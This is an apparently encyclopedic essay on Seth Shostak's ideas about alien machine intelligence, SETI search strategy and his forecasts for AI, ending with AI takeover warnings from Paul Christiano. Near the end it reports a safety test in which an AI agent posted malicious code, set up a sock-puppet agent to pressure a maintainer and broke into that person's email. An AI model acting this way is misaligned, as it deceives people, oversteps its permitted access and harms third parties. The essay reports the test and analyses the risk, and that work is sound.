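| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| Under a year | 20 years | 0.2 |

Garrett uses recent human history as evidence that the windows for detecting civilizations close. In less than 50 years, he writes, the sources of human radio emissions have changed from a few powerful, narrow-band broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices that spread their signals over wide bands. This shows that accidental leakage can fade quickly. It is weaker evidence about deliberate beacons, and Garrett accepts that an advanced AI might build better ones instead of giving them up.

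He recommends looking for things that would last through many changes of technology, above all waste heat. The energy a machine uses ends up as heat, whatever it computes and however it communicates. A Dyson sphere would glow in the infrared, perhaps for millions of years. Ivliev cites a survey called G-HAT, which used data from the infrared satellite WISE to look for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases, which is evidence against the most extreme form of "winner take all", in which one machine intelligence uses most of a galaxy's energy. The survey has no bearing on machines in cold places, because an object at 10 K glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 0.3 millimetres, much longer than WISE could observe. The dust of a Bok globule also glows most strongly at about that wavelength, so a machine that moved there for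 Shostak's reasons would be very hard to distinguish from the dust.

The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb thinks the usual searches may be looking for the wrong kind of signal. In September 2026 he proposed a new field called SETAI, the search for extraterrestrial artificial intelligence, as reported in Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026). He starts from an idea Shostak published sixteen years earlier, that the biological stage of a civilisation may be very short. Loeb adds that machines may have no curiosity about us or wish for company, and may communicate by means we cannot detect, perhaps involving gravitational waves or dark matter.

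In 2016, Shostak considered gravitational waves and neutrinos as ways to send signals but saw little merit in either. In nature, only collapsing stars or merging black holes produce them in large quantities, and he found it hard to imagine aliens merging black holes to send a one-second signal. Garrett thinks neutrinos are more practical because a sender could aim them in a beam.

Loeb's suggestion also makes the idea of machine aliens harder to test. If they may be using channels that we cannot observe, we should expect silence whether or not they exist. Centauri Dreams quotes Rees as saying that we can't tell whether the silence means that advanced civilisations are absent or is "simply their preference". Shostak conceded in the Nautilus essay that SETI can prove that aliens exist but never that they don't.

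Narrower claims can be tested, though. If astronomers checked 3,000 Bok globules and detected nothing, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one globule in 1,000 contained a transmitter that was switched on at the time, pointed at Earth, strong enough to detect and broadcasting on the frequencies they searched. Ivliev similarly argues that the lack of galaxy-sized engineering is evidence only against loud civilisations, but that a careful survey of the Moon and of stable orbits that found nothing would be direct evidence against his quiet probes.

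### Shostak's bet and the search in 2026

Nobody has yet confirmed an alien signal. Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*, reviews the candidates and still rates the 1977 Wow! signal the strongest. An Ohio telescope picked it up for 72 seconds near the frequency of hydrogen, and follow-up searches over the next 22 years never found it. In 2024 one group proposed that a star had made a cold hydrogen cloud flare up, but they could not prove it. Shostak compares the signal to hearing chains rattle in the attic once and never again. Ivliev recommends looking for short signals that do not repeat, but astronomers have no good way to confirm one, as the Wow! signal illustrates.

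The instruments are still improving. Rojas (2026) reports in *AI agents now steer SETI's telescope hunt for alien signals* that software agents now run the SETI Institute's Allen Telescope Array in California and can steer the dishes, correct the data and analyse it in response to a single request in plain language.

In Bremen in about 2003, Shostak first bet coffee on a detection within two dozen years, according to Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out*. That put the deadline at about 2027. Centauri Dreams' *A Hunt for ET in Binary Systems?* (2006) reports that he gave an Ohio audience the same two dozen years in 2006. He repeated the offer at Caltech in 2009 and in his 2012 talk *ET is (probably) out there*. These three later offers moved the deadline to 2030, then 2033, then 2036.

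He told Abbasi that he based the number on guesses of 10,000 to a million broadcasting societies, and on telescopes being able to check a million star systems in that time. This works for the upper figure, because if there are a million broadcasters among 200 billion stars, a random sample of a million stars should include about five of them. With 10,000 broadcasters, the chance of finding even one is about 5 per cent.

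The search has also gone more slowly than he assumed. If the number of stars examined had doubled every 18 months from about 1,000 in 2009, it would have reached about 25,000 by 2016. That year he wrote that a million stars was "hundreds of times" more than astronomers had examined carefully, which implies no more than about 5,000. He blames a shortage of money, and most of the Institute's funding for SETI comes from a few wealthy donors.

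Choosing stars with promising planets improves astronomers' odds only if the broadcasters are there. Shostak's argument about machines implies that most of them could be elsewhere. If he is right, a search of a million planetary systems could find nothing, even in a galaxy full of transmitting machines.

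## Shostak's forecasts for AI and his view of the danger to humans

Shostak has talked about the future of AI on Earth for more than twenty years, usually while explaining what aliens might be like. In Siduri's *Interview with Seth Shostak* (December 2001), for the website Pigdog, he said he could not see why a machine shouldn't think, unless there was "something magical about a brain". He gave no date for when machines would think, and joked that AI researchers were always predicting success right around the corner, but the polygon had a lot of corners.

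Shostak began giving dates for his AI forecasts in 2009. Most come from interviews and talks, and one comes from his short essay for the SETI Institute, *Could this be humanity's last century?* (2016).

| Year | Source | Computers match the brain's raw processing | Machines think as well as people | From one human's intellect to all humanity's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Caltech talk | 2020 | Perhaps not until 2050 or 2100 | 20 years |
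| 2010 | Marketplace, quoting BBC News | – | "Probably" this century | – |
| 2010 | *Looking for E.T.?* | 2040 | – | 5 years |
| January 2016 | *Could this be humanity's last century?* | Already possible | Before 2100 | – |
| September 2016 | *Electronic E.T.* | Already achieved | Maybe 2100, 2150 or 2250 | – |
| About 2021 | The Daily Beast | – | – | 30 years |
| Undated | Abbasi | 2020 | In 10 to 200 years | – |
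| Undated | Gizmodo | – | In 50 to 100 years | – |

At an astrobiology conference in Chicago, Shostak also relayed AI researchers' forecast that machines would overtake humans within 20 to 50 years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*. He admitted that this was "a very speculative talk", and the dates in the table are just as speculative.

### Why the dates disagree

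The forecasts for human-level machines are so broad that they hardly conflict, but those for raw processing do conflict. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they double about 13 times between 2020 and 2040, so the two dates imply estimates of the brain's power that differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

An error of that size is easy to make, because there is no agreed way to count the operations a brain performs. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another. If each synapse handles one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. If each synapse handles a hundred signals a second, and a computer needs a hundred operations to imitate the chemistry of each signal, the figure is 10¹⁸. One of the fastest graphics cards on sale for home computers in 2020 could perform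 about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second. By the lower estimate, Shostak's forecast for 2020 was nearly right for an expensive gaming machine, though too early for the "most home computers" he mentioned to Abbasi. The forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly 30,000 if the higher estimate is correct.

In the 2016 essay, Shostak wrote that a transistor is hundreds of times smaller than a synapse, so the hardware for a human-level mind could already fit in an iPad. This argument compares the size of the parts but leaves out memory. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes, several hundred times what an iPad could hold at the time.

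Even a correct figure for processing speed would not be enough to predict when machines will think. Shostak told Abbasi that even if computers match the brain's processing, that "doesn't mean that they are brains". A fast computer running a spreadsheet is no cleverer than a slow one. To think, a machine also needs the right program, which Shostak described in 2001 as an algorithm with "the same functionality as the brain". The programs that have since come closest acquired their abilities by training on vast amounts of data with thousands of chips at once, so the speed of a home computer was a poor guide to when they would arrive.

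Shostak was less careful in Paoletta's *SETI Astronomer Says Alien Robots Could Be Hiding In Space*, where he asked how smart a three-million-pound artificial brain might be, given what a three-pound one can do. Brain weight alone doesn't determine intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain weighs about 17 pounds and whales have not developed technology such as radio.

The figures in the last column differ because Shostak was guessing, and Green says he "spitballed" the thirty years. He also assumes in all of them a single machine that keeps growing. Software can be copied, so the owner of a program equal to one person can run as many copies as the available chips allow. How soon machines match all of humanity would then depend on chip production as well as on how well machines redesign themselves.

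### The forecasts against AI in 2026

The early end of Shostak's range now looks much more plausible than the late end. AI systems solve problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. They complete programming tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and the companies that build them use them to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. Anyone who still believes thinking machines might not arrive until 2250 would need to explain why progress is about to stop.

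Whether the machines Shostak forecast have already arrived depends on the test. He described to Abbasi a machine that could "take over your job and write articles for Popular Science", which combines a hard test with an easy one. Language models can write the articles, but taking over the job also means finding stories, persuading people to talk and answering for mistakes. In the 2016 essay he set a still harder test, the thinking needed for any white-collar job, "including all the ones at the top". AI has not met it, since people still choose most of the goals and take responsibility for the results.

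Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Shostak's forecast that AI would go from the intelligence of one human to that of all humanity in five years sounded extravagant in 2010, but seems almost slow by comparison.

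All this supports the premise that thinking machines follow radio within a few centuries, at least for humans. If they arrive by about 2030, they will have followed radio by some 130 years, and even the latest date Shostak gives would make the gap only 350 years. He made the forecast well before today's systems existed, so he deserves some credit for it. But we cannot tell from one species whether the path from radio to computers is, as he told Popular Science, "a hard arc to avoid".

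As the worked example showed, his conclusion about aliens depends much less on this interval than on how long the machines last, and as of 2026 there is little evidence about that. Today's systems can act without someone guiding each step. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) relates Christiano's account of a safety test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on an agent based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the person maintaining the code got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

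The agent showed a disturbing degree of initiative, but it was far from independent, because it ran on computers that people had built and supplied with electricity. Shostak's machines would have to find their own materials, make their own chips and repair themselves for thousands or millions of years. Nobody has built a machine that can do this for even a decade. AI now helps design its successors, which is a step towards the self-improvement he described, but people still pay for the computing and decide what to build.

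Shostak was still urging this view on his colleagues in 2009, and it has since gained support among them. Andrew Siemion, who holds the SETI Institute's chair for SETI research, said that whatever the AI agents now steering its telescopes discover may resemble the agents more than the people who made them. Porter (2026) quotes him in *Things That Go Beep in the Night*, an article for Nvidia, the chip maker whose equipment the telescopes use. Siemion was speaking for publicity and offered no new evidence.

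### The horse and the Maserati

Shostak told an audience in San Francisco in 2016 that "it doesn't matter" whether thinking machines arrive in 2100 or 2250. He is right for the purposes of an argument about a galaxy billions of years old, but the date matters a great deal to people, because it determines whether the machines will be a problem for them or for their distant descendants, and how long anyone has to prepare.

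Shostak expects machines to replace us, perhaps after a period of merger. The idea goes back to the 2001 interview, in which Siduri looked forward to having a chip in her brain. Shostak said that hybrid technologies never last very long, and compared the chip to putting a six-cylinder engine in a horse. The engine might make the horse faster, he said, but why not get rid of the horse and have a Ferrari?

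Siduri objected that in this case the horse was building the engine. Someone else pointed out that people stop calling a successful hybrid a hybrid, which makes Shostak's rule hard to refute. Siduri then offered television as a combination of radio and cinema. Shostak answered that television was just radio, then conceded, "maybe you're right".

By 2016, Shostak's analogy used a four-cylinder engine, and a Maserati had replaced the Ferrari. He also expected the hybrid stage to last a little longer than he had before. AI would connect with people's bodies for a while, and eventually people would abandon biology and become fully digital.

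Siduri's objection is good, and the later version does not answer it. An engineer who wants only speed has no use for the horse, but people who add machine parts to themselves presumably want to be around to enjoy the benefits, and will give up the last of their biology only if they believe they will survive the change. Philosophers have long disputed whether a digital copy of a mind would be the same person, a question Shostak's comparison does not address. Taken literally, the comparison describes replacement, since no part of the horse ends up in the Maserati.

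### Humanity's last century

In his January 2016 essay, Shostak suggested that people alive in this century might "usher in the last act for Homo sapiens". He had in mind three developments other than war or climate change. He wrote that terrorism and climate change were serious but manageable.

The first was a full understanding of biology at the molecular level. People would use it to cure diseases, then to improve their children, and could eventually produce descendants as different from us as dogs are from grey wolves. The second was settlement of nearby space. Shostak thought we would use up the easily recoverable copper, zinc and platinum-group metals within decades and turn to asteroids for more. He preferred huge orbiting habitats to colonies on the Moon or Mars. Separate populations living in unfamiliar surroundings would slowly diverge, and after a thousand years Martian colonists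 might no longer resemble people on Earth.

AI was the third, and he expected it to bring the most dramatic change because it would replace our descendants with "our engineered successors" rather than improve them. He left open the possibility that we could preserve ourselves and our culture by putting chips in our brains or uploading our minds to the machines, but either way the result would not be Homo sapiens as we have known it.

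The essay claims less than its title suggests. Towards the end, Shostak allows that some of this may not happen by 2100 and asks whether anyone really doubts that it will happen within a thousand years, which is a much safer and less urgent claim. The three developments could also conflict. Orbiting habitats for unlimited numbers of people make sense if there will be people to fill them, but his machines would not need air or gravity.

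Shostak called the changes "not necessarily bad" and told readers who found them gloomy that they were missing the big picture. Patel went further in Inverse's *SETI Research Head Seth Shostak Says the 21st Century Might Be Humanity's Last*, presenting the end of humanity as something to look forward to, provided that "we tread wisely". Both the enthusiasm and the condition are Patel's, and Shostak did not discuss what treading wisely would involve. Shostak came closest to calling replacement an achievement when he told Green, around 2021, that "the most important thing we're doing in this century is inventing our successors", but "important" is a neutral word and he did not add that this was good.

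He sounded more uneasy in 2001, when he told Siduri that machines would end up "running the planet". He called this "sort of discouraging" because humans would become second-class. But he doubted that machines would destroy humans, saying, "You don't deliberately kill your goldfish just because you're smarter than they are." He suggested that humans might become pets.

This is not very reassuring, because people have driven many species to extinction without wanting to kill them, by clearing the land they lived on. Shostak's machines need energy and materials above all, and Earth has both. If the first machines to appear could dominate a galaxy, as he suggested in 2010, it is hard to see why they would leave Earth to humans. They would need some reason to value us, and he has not explained what would give them one.

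### Safeguards

Shostak does not propose a safeguard, a law or a limit on AI research in any of these interviews, talks and essays. He did identify one reason why limits would be difficult when he said in 2001 that anyone who could build such a machine would want to, because "if you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it". Dick made the same point about whole societies. Shostak used it to explain why machines would end up in charge, then went straight on to discuss how well they would travel between the stars.

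Big Picture Science, the radio show he presents with the journalist Molly Bentley, has given more attention to the dangers. In *AI: Where Does It End?*, recorded before an audience in Seattle, the hosts interviewed Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and the computer scientist Mark Hill (Big Picture Science, 2020). They discussed a Hippocratic Oath for AI researchers and the need for constraints such as an "off switch", and Bentley asked who decides on the ethics of creating AI. In another episode, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Martin Rees explained why he is optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. These are the guests' subjects and opinions, and Shostak may not share them.

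The show became independent of the SETI Institute in January 2025 and kept both hosts. It has since listed an episode called *Skeptic Check: Into the DeepSeek*, a play on the name of a Chinese AI company. Shostak seems to have published little or nothing about the AI systems of 2023 to 2026. His most recent known forecasts are his remarks to Green, which predate ChatGPT.

Christiano also expects that machines could soon be in charge, but he talks about it very differently. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would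 die. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Shostak made his jokes about goldfish and sports cars when the machines seemed decades away, and he was mostly interested in what such machines implied about aliens. Christiano is talking about people now alive. He has called on AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he hopes governments will slow the technology down.
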